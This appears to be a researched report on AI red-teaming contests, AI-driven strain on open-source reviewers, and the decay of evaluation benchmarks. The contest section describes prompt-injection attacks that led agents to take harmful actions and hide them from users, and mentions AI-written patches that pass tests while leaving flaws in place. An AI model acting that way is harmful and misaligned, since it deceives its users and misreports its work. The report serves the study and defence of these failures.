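Google DeepMind's easy exam is meant to measure reliability separately from capability. Kelly and colleagues put each question in a family of four closely related prompts and ran every prompt repeatedly. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all scored between 98.5% and 100% when they had several chances to succeed, but their scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4% when they had to succeed every time. But the 12 include both leading models and faster ones, so the more reliable models may simply be the more capable ones. Ren and colleagues' method could test this by comparing the reliability scores with results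 on harder capability tests.

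## Crowdsourced red-teaming datasets

Contests that pay people to make models fail also produce red-teaming datasets. Contestants try to make a model break a rule rather than answer a question incorrectly, and the organisers record every attempt.

Organisers usually recruit at a hackers' convention or through an online community. They choose the models and write scenarios, each with its own definition of success. Contestants type in an attack and, if it seems to have worked, submit the model's response for judging. A program, a language model or a person judges whether the attack succeeded, and that verdict becomes the entry's label in the dataset. Prizes depend on the number of successes, on speed, or on a score that combines several measures. Afterwards the organisers remove some of the repeated entries and decide who may see the rest.

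The organisers' press release, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, reports that 2,244 people tested models from eight developers at the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas in August 2023. Each contestant had 50 minutes and a choice of 21 tasks, and seven judges scored the results, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. The organisers called the resulting dataset "semi-public" in their summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024).

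HackAPrompt, an online contest, had ended two months earlier. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes how contestants tried to make models abandon tasks such as translation and print "I have been PWNED" (hacker slang for "beaten").

Gray Swan has since run larger paid contests with the UK AI Security Institute. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a spring 2025 contest in which contestants attacked AI agents in 44 invented settings, such as a clinic and a pharmaceutical sales office. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a late 2025 contest in which contestants could attack only by planting text in material the agent would read, such as an email.

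| | DEF CON, 2023 | HackAPrompt, 2023 | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 2,244 | Over 2,800 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prizes | A graphics card | $37,500, partly in credits | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Volume | About 165,000 messages | About 600,000 prompts | 1.8 million attempts, 62,000 successful | 271,588 attempts, 8,648 successful |
| What counted as success | Judges' scores | The model printed an exact phrase or a secret key | The agent broke a stated rule | The agent took a specified harmful action and, usually, hid it from the user |
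| Release | "Semi-public" | Everything | 4,700 attacks, kept for a private ranking | 95 attacks and the test software |

The prizes in the two Gray Swan contests come to about $3 and $5 per successful attack, not counting staff and computing costs. Prizes have risen since. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports a $300,000 pool for a contest in October and November 2026, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Gray Swan also offers certificates and invites top performers to do professional testing, so contestants can use the work as evidence of their skill.

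### A few busy contestants

A contest that rewards the number of successes should attract some people who treat it almost as a job. In late 2025, the 50 most active of the 464 contestants made about 88% of attempts, an average of about 4,800 each, compared with about 80 each for the rest.

Dziemian and colleagues suspect that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, but persistence may explain more of that influence than skill does. The 50 people with the most successes accounted for about 88% of all successes, and the 50 with the most attempts made about the same share of all attempts. If these are the same people, they succeeded no more often per attempt than the others did.

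The imbalance probably did little harm to the comparison between models. Most models faced 130 to 160 different attackers, and those with more attackers did not clearly fail more often. The organisers also hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each contestant, so that contestants could not choose targets by reputation.

A time limit spreads the work more evenly. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports 2,702 submissions from the 2,244 people at DEF CON, an average of 1.2 each. But the 50-minute limit is too short for some targets. In Gray Swan's first contest, in 2024, the best-defended models took many hours of attempts.

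### Repeated attacks

Contestants who find a successful attack can often win more by adapting it than by looking for a different one. The HackAPrompt organisers found contestants entering the same text repeatedly, and they released the data without cleaning it. Dziemian and colleagues removed exact repeats, but this check misses attempts that differ by a single comma. They acknowledge that some contestants may have used one strategy many times, but left those attempts in because they saw no clear way to correct for them.

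Their search for near-copies nevertheless found fewer than one might expect. They looked for groups of very similar successful attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five groups containing 117 attacks, at most about 4% of those searched. This figure probably underestimates the repetition, because it leaves out rewordings within one or two scenarios, where reuse is easiest.

There is also little sign that contestants mainly copied one another. The four groups of attacks that covered the most scenarios each had a single contributor, and only the fifth had several. If successful approaches had spread quickly, success rates should have climbed during the contest, but they stayed roughly constant for most models, with a few jumps when somebody found an approach that worked widely. Zou and colleagues likewise found that most successful attacks in the earlier contest suited a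 particular model and scenario.

Repeated attacks in a dataset matter to anyone who trains a defence on it. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment that used two automated attack tools in place of human contestants. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. Researchers trained one copy of a model on each collection, then tried three new attacks on both copies. The most effective new attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11 of 40. The researchers think this is partly because the larger collection contained many rewordings of the same few attacks. The test was small, but three of the four set-ups showed the same pattern.

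DEF CON's organisers tried a different payment rule in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) explains that contestants had to document flaws in one model instead of collecting one-off prompts that worked on several. After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the reward for a general flaw tenfold to $500 and added a $50 payment for a single valid example, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. The $500 reward required varied examples that together showed a pattern.

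### Harms that are easy to score

Schulhoff and colleagues chose a fixed phrase as a stand-in for dangerous output because a program could check for it and it would do no harm. The substitution is doubtful, since a model may resist a request for weapons instructions more strongly than a request to print something silly. The phrase also limits later uses of the data. *Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) replaced the phrase in HackAPrompt entries with random strings before using them, presumably so that its detector would not simply learn to recognise the phrase.

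HackAPrompt's scoring rule shows how directly points can steer effort. A successful prompt earned

$$s = m\,d\,(L-n)$$

where $d$ is the difficulty of the challenge, $n$ is the prompt's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and $L$ is a large constant. The multiplier $m$ was 2 for ChatGPT and 1 for the other two models. A prompt that beat ChatGPT therefore outscored any prompt that beat another model on the same challenge, unless it was longer than half of $L$. The organisers had expected GPT-3, the default choice, to be the most popular target, but it received only 10% of the practice attempts. ChatGPT received 49%, and a third model, which had its own $2,000 prize, received 41%.

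Later contests covered more realistic harms, but organisers still favoured those that a program could recognise. In late 2025, 39 of the 41 scenarios relied at least partly on an automatic check that the agent had taken a particular action. The organisers chose the scenarios before anyone entered, so contestants' incentives did not cause this. DEF CON's 2023 contest used human judges, so it could include political misinformation and bias. ITPro Today reports that contestants there found it hard to make models break their own rules but easy to make them state falsehoods. Paying a flat sum per success would therefore have drawn effort towards the falsehoods.

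Using language models as judges lets a contest score more kinds of harm, but contestants can exploit the judges' mistakes. One task in the spring 2025 contest was to make an agent speak French against its instructions. A contestant got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the automatic judge accepted this as French. Another task was to make the agent knowingly overcharge for insulin, and a contestant won by persuading it that the price was fair. Contestants whose attacks the judge rejected could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK institute. They had no reason to appeal undeserved successes, so the appeals could correct only wrongly rejected attacks. Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge to choose the 4,700 attacks for their benchmark, but they do not estimate how many of the 62,000 successes were false.

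Rewarding successful attacks also skews a dataset towards attacks on weaker models. In the benchmark of 2,679 attacks from late 2025, 344 had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 on Claude Opus 4.5, although the organisers had capped the number of attacks for each model and scenario. The few that had worked on Opus were the most informative, because they also worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus.

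### Contestants and the people at risk

People who enter hacking contests may not notice harms that affect others. The organisers published little about who took part, but the details they did publish describe a varied group. HackAPrompt drew entrants from more than 50 countries. DEF CON's organisers flew in 220 students from 18 American states. The most successful contestant on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

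The gap in language coverage is clearer. When Dziemian and colleagues used a language model to label the attempts in their contest, it found non-English text or switching between languages in only 1,550 of them, about 0.6%. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), on a Singapore government exercise, describes red-teaming as mostly focused on the West. The exercise included 54 experts in subjects such as linguistics and sociology from nine Asia-Pacific countries, and more than 300 people took part online. The *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* from IMDA, the government agency that organised the exercise, describes tests of four models for cultural stereotypes in English and regional languages.

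How much the difference matters depends on the harm. In a contest about hijacking agents, contestants need to resemble attackers, but it matters little whether they resemble the victims. For stereotypes, resembling the victims matters more, because an outsider may not recognise an insult. Gray Swan's contestants are also becoming more specialised. Its chief executive told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company has added beginners' challenges to train new contestants.

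### Why the data ages

An attack dataset records what worked against particular versions of particular models. When Schulhoff and colleagues reran prompts that had beaten ChatGPT, many failed against a newer version. They suspect that OpenAI had been working to block such attacks. Later models can also resist attacks written for other models. The benchmark's attacks succeeded 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the late 2025 contest, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage because the benchmark included 344 attacks chosen for having beaten it. But even if all 344 had worked again, 37% of the rest would have succeeded against it.

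Some of the apparent ageing is chance. One HackAPrompt model ran on fixed, downloadable files, yet almost 10% of the prompts that had succeeded against it failed when rerun. All of those failures were on a challenge with a randomly generated key. In the late 2025 contest, many attacks failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model. Contestants could try as often as they liked and submit their best result. An attack that works one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, and it would then get the same label as an attack that always works.

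The products also change, and an attack on a chatbot may have no equivalent for an agent that reads email and makes purchases. Gray Swan and its partners have therefore repeated the hijacking contest with new scenarios and models. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists one round in late 2025 and five between January and August 2026. Repeating the contest keeps the tests current, but each round needs more prize money and more work from a shrinking group of capable contestants.

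### Who may see the attacks

Published attacks help attackers, but they also let developers test and train their models and let researchers study how models fail. HackAPrompt's organisers released all their data at once and decided that AI companies did not need private access first. They argued that many jailbreaks were already online and that their data contained nothing harmful enough to cause damage. They had not checked all of it, though, and the same paper warned that it might contain offensive material. Still, the risk was small because most of the prompts were meant to make a model output a harmless phrase.

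Successful attacks on agents are more dangerous because criminals could adapt them to products in use. After the late 2025 contest, access depended on who was asking:

| Who | What they can get |
| --- | --- |
| Anyone | The test software and 95 attacks that beat Qwen3 VL but no closed model |
| Anyone, on request | A test of their model on the full benchmark |
| Partner AI developers | All attacks on their own models and on models that anyone can download |
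| The UK and US government institutes | Everything |

This makes most of the dataset a club good. Outside researchers can't inspect most of the attacks for false successes or use them to train a defence, and they depend on the organisers to run any test on the full set. The free sample is a poor substitute. The organisers chose attacks that every closed model in the test had resisted, so the sample can't show which of those models is safer. But restricted access gives developers a reason to sponsor the contests, since partners receive data that others do not. Gray Swan also runs private contests, in which vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements.

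Publishing the attacks after a delay would give developers time to improve their defences, and would still let outsiders check the labels and study how models fail. The delay would do less to protect people who run downloaded models, because a company can update a model on its own servers but can't replace copies that other people have already saved.

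## Review capacity and AI-written contributions

Contest organisers plan their judging around a fixed closing date, but a shared software project takes proposals all year from anyone with an account, and only a few people know the code well enough to check them. Those people gain little from checking. A contributor can mention an accepted change in a job application, but a reviewer who spends an evening working out that a proposal is wrong has no similar achievement to list. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) describes growing queues of open pull requests, contributors waiting for decisions, and maintainers at risk of burnout.

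Suppose a team has 40 hours a week for reviewing and each submission takes 1.5 hours. Twenty submissions a week need 30 hours, so the team can clear them. Sixty need 90 hours, so the backlog grows by 50 hours a week. In general, with $\lambda$ submissions a week, $h$ hours for each and $C$ hours of capacity, the backlog grows each week by

$$\lambda h - C$$

whenever that is positive, which here means above about 27 submissions. A short flood can do long damage. After ten weeks of sixty submissions, the team is 500 hours behind. If submissions then drop back to twenty, it has ten spare hours a week and needs almost a year to catch up.

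AI has changed $\lambda$ much more than $C$. The maintainers of Godot, a free program for making video games, write that pull requests now take less effort to make and arrive in greater numbers, but each one takes as much work to review as before and the number of reviewers has stayed the same. They add that they were already short of reviewers before AI but had managed to ignore the shortage.

### What curl did about its bounty

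The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data with perhaps thirty billion installations. Daniel Stenberg founded it and works on it full time. In 2019 the project began offering a bounty for reports of security flaws. The reports led to 87 confirmed flaws, and the project paid out more than $100,000. For years, over 15% of reports described real flaws, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. If each report takes 1.5 hours to check, the time needed to find one real flaw would rise from about 10 hours to 30.

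Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that about a fifth of the reports curl received were "AI slop", low-quality material that people produce in bulk with AI. Curl was receiving only about two reports a week at the time, but some took a long time to disprove, and the work was demoralising.

The project stopped paying bounties on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive for invented reports. Stenberg had considered charging people to submit reports instead, but thought handling payments from many countries would create more work and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. Bounties can't fully explain the slop, because other open source projects that paid them, including Ruby and Rails, saw no similar rise in reports.

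Reports fell at first, but curl had also moved its reporting to a different website. When it moved back in March, still without paying, the number of reports doubled again. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, writes that slop had stopped being a problem, although almost every report now involved AI, and that the share of confirmed flaws had returned to about 15–16%. Ending the bounty may have driven away the time-wasters, but AI models had also become much better at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that their scores on one test rose from under 20% to over 85% between the start of 2025 and 2026. The two changes came too close together for anyone to separate their effects.

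Good reports then overloaded curl more than bad ones had. By May the project was getting more than one a day, and each real flaw needs a patch, a search for when it entered the code, and a public notice. Stenberg, who normally works 50 hours a week, was working more than ever, and his wife had begun to worry. On 26 October the project started sending all reports of low- and medium-severity flaws to its public issue tracker, where outsiders can help assess and fix them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws.

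### Rules for strangers

Ghostty, a free terminal program, limits who may submit code. Its creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, uses AI heavily and doesn't object to others doing so. In August 2025 he required contributors to disclose AI use, and within weeks about half of all pull requests disclosed it, according to SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source*. Disclosure wasn't enough, and since February 2026 newcomers have also needed someone to vouch for them, according to codenote's *How OSS Contribution Policies Changed in Response to AI Slop*. To request this, they open a discussion and explain in their own words what they want to change and why. Ghostty also tells people not to contribute if they can't explain their code without AI's help.

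Hashimoto has released the vouching system for other projects to use. Willison explains in *Vouch* that each project decides who can vouch for whom and can also "denounce" bad contributors, which blocks them.

Godot announced a stricter policy in 2026. People with three or fewer accepted pull requests need permission before they propose new features or large rewrites, so they have to start with bug fixes and documentation. Humans must write all code, apart from small conveniences such as autocomplete. Contributors may not use AI to write messages to maintainers, except to translate them.

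Godot's maintainers say that reviewing is tedious, but that they find it rewarding when their comments teach somebody who may later become a maintainer. If the contributor only pastes the comments into a model, nobody learns anything, and it is harder for reviewers to justify spending their free time on the work. Hashimoto likewise told SpecStory that he sees no need to put the same effort into feedback for an AI. In the terms of Bitzer and colleagues' model, reviewers lose part of the pleasure of giving. AI can therefore reduce the supply of reviewing while increasing the demand for it.

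Most projects with an AI policy are more permissive than Godot. In May 2026, Hora and Robbes searched the contribution rules of 1,000 popular GitHub projects and found 118 AI policies (*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, 2026). Of these, 78% allow AI help (51% welcome it and 27% merely permit it) and 22% discourage it. Just over half (51%) require disclosure, and 74% require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who has read the work, understands it and takes responsibility for it.

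These percentages are shares of the 118 policies. Of the 1,000 projects, only 6% were found to require disclosure and 9% to require a human in the loop. Many policies are also vague, asking for disclosure only when AI's part was "significant" or "meaningful". Maintainers have no reliable way to detect undisclosed AI use, so a disclosure rule works best on people who were already careful. Maintainers can ask questions to test whether a contributor understands the code, but that takes more reviewing time.

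### Finding faults faster than fixing them

The largest public record of AI-found flaws comes from Anthropic, whose Project Glasswing uses its models to search widely used software. In *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, an Infosecurity Magazine article, Poireault (2026) reports on a critical analysis of Anthropic's public ledger by the security firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

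Anthropic (2026) gives a higher number of fixes in its own figures for the same date, 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers (3,225 of them directly by Anthropic) | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

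Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the two counts of fixes differ because the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report, whereas VulnCheck used the ledger's "fixed" label. Maintainers have fixed about 12% of reported flaws by the first count and 4% by VulnCheck's.

Both figures partly reflect how new the reports are. Patches take time, and Anthropic added 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries after 8 September, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as repeats of Anthropic's own findings, though VulnCheck treats them as a sign that other people had found the flaws first. VulnCheck sells data about security flaws, which may explain its harsh tone. Still, the ledger gained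 only 15 fixes in the eight weeks after 8 September, so the gap between finding and fixing was widening fast.

Possible flaws also wait in a queue for human review before any report reaches a maintainer. The outside firms had reviewed only a sixth of them, and Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step. If a company with Anthropic's money can't get enough checking done, the shortage comes from a lack of skilled reviewers as well as from reliance on unpaid volunteers.

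Anthropic's response was a service that sends reports, without human review, to projects that ask for them. Curl received 45 reports. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, counted five security flaws, 36 ordinary bugs, three reports that described no bug, and one that was entirely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have created the flaw it described. In total, 91% of the reports identified a real fault and 11% identified a security flaw, and curl's team had to sort them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service to projects that can already keep up with serious reports, which rules out those with the worst backlogs.

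### When AI agents become the users

AI may also weaken maintainers' reasons to supply software. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren et al., 2026) models this effect. In "vibe coding", an AI agent chooses open source packages and assembles them into a program. The agent's user may never read a package's documentation, visit its website or report a bug, but many maintainers get their clients, donations and reputation through such contact.

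Suppose a share $v$ of all use goes through AI agents. Software becomes cheaper to develop, because developers benefit from the agents too. But the maintainer's average reward per user, $\pi$, falls to $1-v$ of its old level $\pi_0$. The number of packages developed will hold up only if

$$\frac{\pi}{\pi_0} \ge (1-v)^{\omega}$$

where $\omega$ is about 0.1 for the model's preferred values. If agents account for 70% of use, development costs fall by about 12%, which could make up for an 11% fall in the reward per user. The reward actually falls by 70%.

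With the same values, the model's formulas give the following changes:

| | Only developers have adopted AI | Users have switched as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Packages developed | +16% | −74% |
| Packages shared with the public | No change | −70% |
| Average quality of shared packages | +5% | −5% |
| Benefit to users | +5% | −36% |

The early gains could therefore mislead people about the long-term effect. But the large losses depend on the assumption that maintainers' rewards come entirely from direct contact with users. The volunteers in Lakhani and Wolf's survey mostly gave other reasons for contributing, such as learning and needing the software themselves. Koren and co-authors calculate that if agents' users contributed nothing, 84% of the reward would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software, such as grants. They consider that unlikely for open source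 in general and suggest that AI companies share their subscription income with maintainers. That share is more plausible in AI safety, because salaries, grants and authorship already provide much of the reward. The model also leaves out reviewing, so it can't predict how the backlog would change.

### AI as reviewer and repairer

AI could increase review capacity as well as use it up. The team with sixty submissions a week would keep up if AI cut the review time for each from 90 minutes to 40.

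The available measurements don't yet show that AI review reduces maintainers' workload. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compares maintainers' activity on GitHub before and after they adopted Copilot, GitHub's AI reviewer. Afterwards, they handled roughly 10% more pull requests and 13% more review comments. People submitted about 8% more pull requests and bots about 5% more, so some of the new capacity seems to have attracted new work. This is a good result if the extra changes were worth having and each took little time, but these figures measure activity, not hours or quality. Maintainers may also have adopted the tool just as their projects were becoming busier.

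The case for using AI to find faults is much stronger. AI-powered tools found all three of the flaws that curl was preparing to announce in December 2025, and Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* describes trying two AI reviewers on his own code. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher using the company's scanner found one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. The report included a working demonstration, and the curl team confirmed it within hours.

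Repair is harder to delegate to AI models. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. The models seldom fixed one completely without changing something else. Some patches blocked only some of the ways to exploit the vulnerability, and others passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult cases are a poor guide to routine repairs, and newer models may do better. But a patch that passes its tests without solving the problem is especially hard to review.

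More checking before a report is sent seems to help. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search that has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, each with a second check and evidence that a maintainer can follow. The projects have fixed 80% of them. He has reported about eight flaws per project and Anthropic an average of 7.5, so the number per project doesn't explain why his are fixed much more often than Anthropic's. Differences in the projects or the age of the reports might explain it, and his figures are self-reported.

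Stenberg asks anyone who reports a flaw for a short summary written by a human, a program that reproduces the problem, and, if possible, a patch. AI makes the program and the patch easier for the sender to produce, and they save the maintainers time even when the patch is imperfect.

### When effort stops being a signal

Before AI, the effort of writing a convincing change deterred some unskilled contributors, so reviewers had less bad work to sort out. Suppose a contributor is willing to spend up to five hours to get a change accepted. A skilled programmer needs three hours to write a convincing one, and an unskilled programmer needs twelve. Only the skilled programmer will bother, so a convincing submission is evidence of skill. If AI cuts the time to ten minutes for both, both will submit, and the reviewer can no longer tell them apart by how polished the work looks.

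A project can respond by reducing the reward, as curl did, or by asking for something that is still hard to fake, such as a demonstration that runs or a record of accepted work. Vouching rules rely on other people's judgement of the contributor. Maintainers gave weight to reputation long before AI, but these rules make it a condition of entry, which is hard on capable people who know nobody. The gifted administrator at a small college could once get noticed by sending in good code, but now has to find a sponsor first. Some projects have stopped accepting outside contributions altogether. The drawing software tldraw began automatically rejecting all outside pull requests in January 2026, according to codenote's chronology.

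Contributors will also find it harder to show their skill. Anthony Duong's record of accepted code helped persuade a funder, but a similar record will be weaker evidence once an agent could have written most of it. Project titles that depend on years of good judgement should hold their value better. Even in 2000, employers seemed to pay Apache contributors for their rank rather than the number of changes they made.

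AI safety projects that collect code can at least run it, though Inspect Evals has stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Test questions are harder to check. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam could skip the longest checks, so they had to rely partly on how convincing a solution looked. A detailed explanation used to be some evidence that the contributor had worked through the problem, but a model can now write one for a wrong answer in seconds.

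## How evaluations and incident databases decay after release

Reviewers usually check a contribution once, when it arrives, but people may go on using it for years. *Maintenance decay* is the loss of reliability or usefulness of a released resource when nobody keeps it up to date. It takes several forms, and users find out about them in different ways:

| Form of decay | What goes wrong | How users tend to find out |
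| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken dependencies | Software, websites or data that the resource relies on change | A crash, or not at all |
| Uncorrected errors | Mistakes from the day of release stay in | Somebody investigates an odd result |
| Outdated content | AI systems or their harms outgrow the questions or categories | Scores bunch at the top, or new cases fit nowhere |
| Loss of maintainers | The people who know how to make repairs leave | Nobody answers a bug report |

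Once the maintainers have gone, the other faults are likely to be permanent.

### Terminal-Bench after a few months

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a benchmark of 89 tasks that AI agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. Before its release, people and language models reviewed the tasks and testers looked for ways to cheat, which is more checking than most benchmarks get. Users still filed more than 50 reports of faulty tasks within months. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Benchmarks as Software* and found that 28 of the 89 tasks needed repair.

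In 12 of the 28, something outside the task had changed since release, such as a software package or a website. Buchanan and colleagues call this "task drift". In 16, the instructions and the automatic test disagreed. One test, for example, failed any agent that altered a single byte of a database file, which the instructions hadn't forbidden. Eight tasks had problems with their computing environment, such as too little memory or disk space. (Some tasks had more than one fault.)

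So 16 of the faulty tasks had not drifted at all, and most of their faults were probably there on the day of release. Even so, 12 drifting tasks out of 89 is 13% of the benchmark. If that took six months and the rate stayed the same, the share of tasks that had drifted after two years would be

$$1-\left(\tfrac{77}{89}\right)^4 \approx 44\%$$

Multiple-choice questions should last longer, since they don't install software or consult websites.

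Buchanan and colleagues then ran 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. Scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and agents moved by up to three places in the ranking, though the overall order stayed much the same. Mistaken tests seem to have distorted the scores more than drift did. Agents had been solving five tasks in valid ways that the tests rejected. After repair, pass rates on those five rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, which accounts for about 63% of the total change on the repaired tasks.

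Detecting drift takes fairly little effort. Each task comes with a solution known to be correct, which maintainers can rerun regularly. If a solution that used to pass now fails, something has changed. Every case of drift in Terminal-Bench broke the known solution.

Mistakes present at release are harder to find automatically. The researchers' AI auditor flagged about 35 tasks, of which 20 were on the final list of 28 repairs. These figures may overstate the auditor's performance, because it helped draw up the list. On 34 tasks from other benchmarks, human reviewers agreed with 12 of its 14 flags. But it missed a wrong answer in Lab-Bench, a biology benchmark from FutureHouse, and a question in Humanity's Last Exam with two plausible answers.

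### Failures that nobody notices

A silent failure is worse than a crash because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) describes one in a benchmark of methods that trace a fault in a large online service to the component that caused it. The benchmark's software didn't specify which version of a dependency to install. With the wrong version, one method failed, and the program reported the input table's columns, in their original order, as the method's answer to every case. Anybody reading the scores would have concluded that the method was bad. The benchmark's current release includes a fix.

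Programmers can prevent some of this by *pinning* dependencies, or recording the exact versions to install, but many don't. Chu and colleagues found that 21 of 27 safety benchmark repositories used OpenAI's software library and six of those had dependency faults. Four of the six used the library's old commands without specifying an old version. The other two mixed old and new commands, so no single version would run them. One tester rewrote the commands and the other added code to make the old ones work, but neither could be sure of having restored the original test.

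Someone repairing an evaluation would normally compare the new results with the original ones, but the original ones are often missing. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, checked whether someone could reconstruct a published claim from the evidence attached to each of 124 evaluations from Inspect Evals. They could do it for 14. The other 110 may still run, because the code was typically there, but the original model outputs, the decisions of a judging model, or the link between the outputs and the claim was missing.

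The missing details can matter even when the outputs survive. AgentDojo, which tests whether attackers can hijack an agent, has more than one documented way of counting successful attacks. On the published count, attackers succeeded 20.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 27.2% of the time against GPT-4o-mini. Another count of the same attacks gives 32.0% and 19.7%, which reverses the order of the two models. Claude 3.5 ranks safest on both counts.

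Maintainers can't recover a model's original outputs later if nobody saved them. A new run produces new outputs, possibly from an updated model, and companies eventually withdraw old models. Saving the outputs at release would take the authors little effort, but it mainly helps someone who wants to check their work two years later.

### When maintainers leave

*On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) examined 1,932 popular projects on GitHub and found that 315 (16%) had been abandoned. New core developers took over 128 of these, so about 10% of the sample remained abandoned. Popular projects should find new developers more easily than a benchmark that only a few research groups use.

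*Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (2017) reports mostly mundane reasons why developers stopped working on their projects. Thirty had lost interest, sometimes after changing jobs, and another 30 had given up because of a stronger competitor. Twenty-one thought their project was obsolete. Seventeen said theirs was finished, so an inactive project has not necessarily failed. A small tool built on stable software may need no attention for years, but an evaluation that downloads data and calls a company's model is more likely to need maintenance.

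The number of people who understand the code also matters. *MALTA* (2026) cites research that found abandonment more likely when a project has a low "bus factor", the smallest number of people whose departure would cripple it. Academic projects often depend on one student, whose departure date is known in advance. An AI engineer interviewed for *Internal Vulnerabilities, External Threats* (2025) had relied on a tool for labelling deep-learning data until its developer graduated and "no one maintained it". This is only one anecdote, though, and *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned* (2025) argues that research software lasts longer than people expect.

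Users are slow to react when a project is abandoned. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges in Open Source Software* (2024) reports that abandonment was common among widely used packages on npm, the main source of free JavaScript code. Hundreds of thousands of other projects depended directly on the abandoned packages, and most never removed or replaced them. Projects were more likely to do so if the maintainer had publicly announced the abandonment.

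Announcing that a benchmark is deprecated takes so little work that even a departing maintainer could do it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a standard notice stating which version has problems, what they mean for past results and what to use instead. Its example is a hypothetical notice for SWE-bench, a programming benchmark on which reviewers had judged 38.3% of sampled problems too vaguely described. The notice has a blank for the issuing institution's name. Benchmark authors may prefer not to issue a notice against their own work, so it would help if somebody else could.

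### The xz backdoor

A departing or exhausted maintainer may also hand a project to the wrong person. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, an npm package, passed it to a volunteer who added code to steal cryptocurrency.

The most serious known attempt involved xz, a free compression program that most versions of Linux include. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years, largely alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The following spring, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and urged Collin to add another maintainer. Investigators later suspected that these accounts belonged to the same operation. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Tan gradually took on more of the work, and by 2023 was publishing releases.

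The version that Tan released in February 2024 contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than normal, investigated, and published a warning on 29 March. By then, the compromised versions had reached mainly test and fast-moving editions of Linux. Within a few more months, they might have reached a large share of the world's servers.

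In Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, an unwanted job goes to the person who benefits most relative to the burden of doing it. When maintenance of a widely used program is neglected, that person may be an attacker, because control of the program can be worth far more to a criminal or a spy than a working program is to any honest user.

Rules that admit only trusted contributors would probably not have stopped Tan, who had done good work for more than two years. A second active maintainer might have stopped the attack by examining the releases, since part of it was in the package Tan published but not in the public copy of the code. Evaluation projects are a plausible target for the same approach because their code often runs on computers that hold passwords for expensive AI services, and some of those computers belong to governments.

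### Inspect Evals runs short of staff

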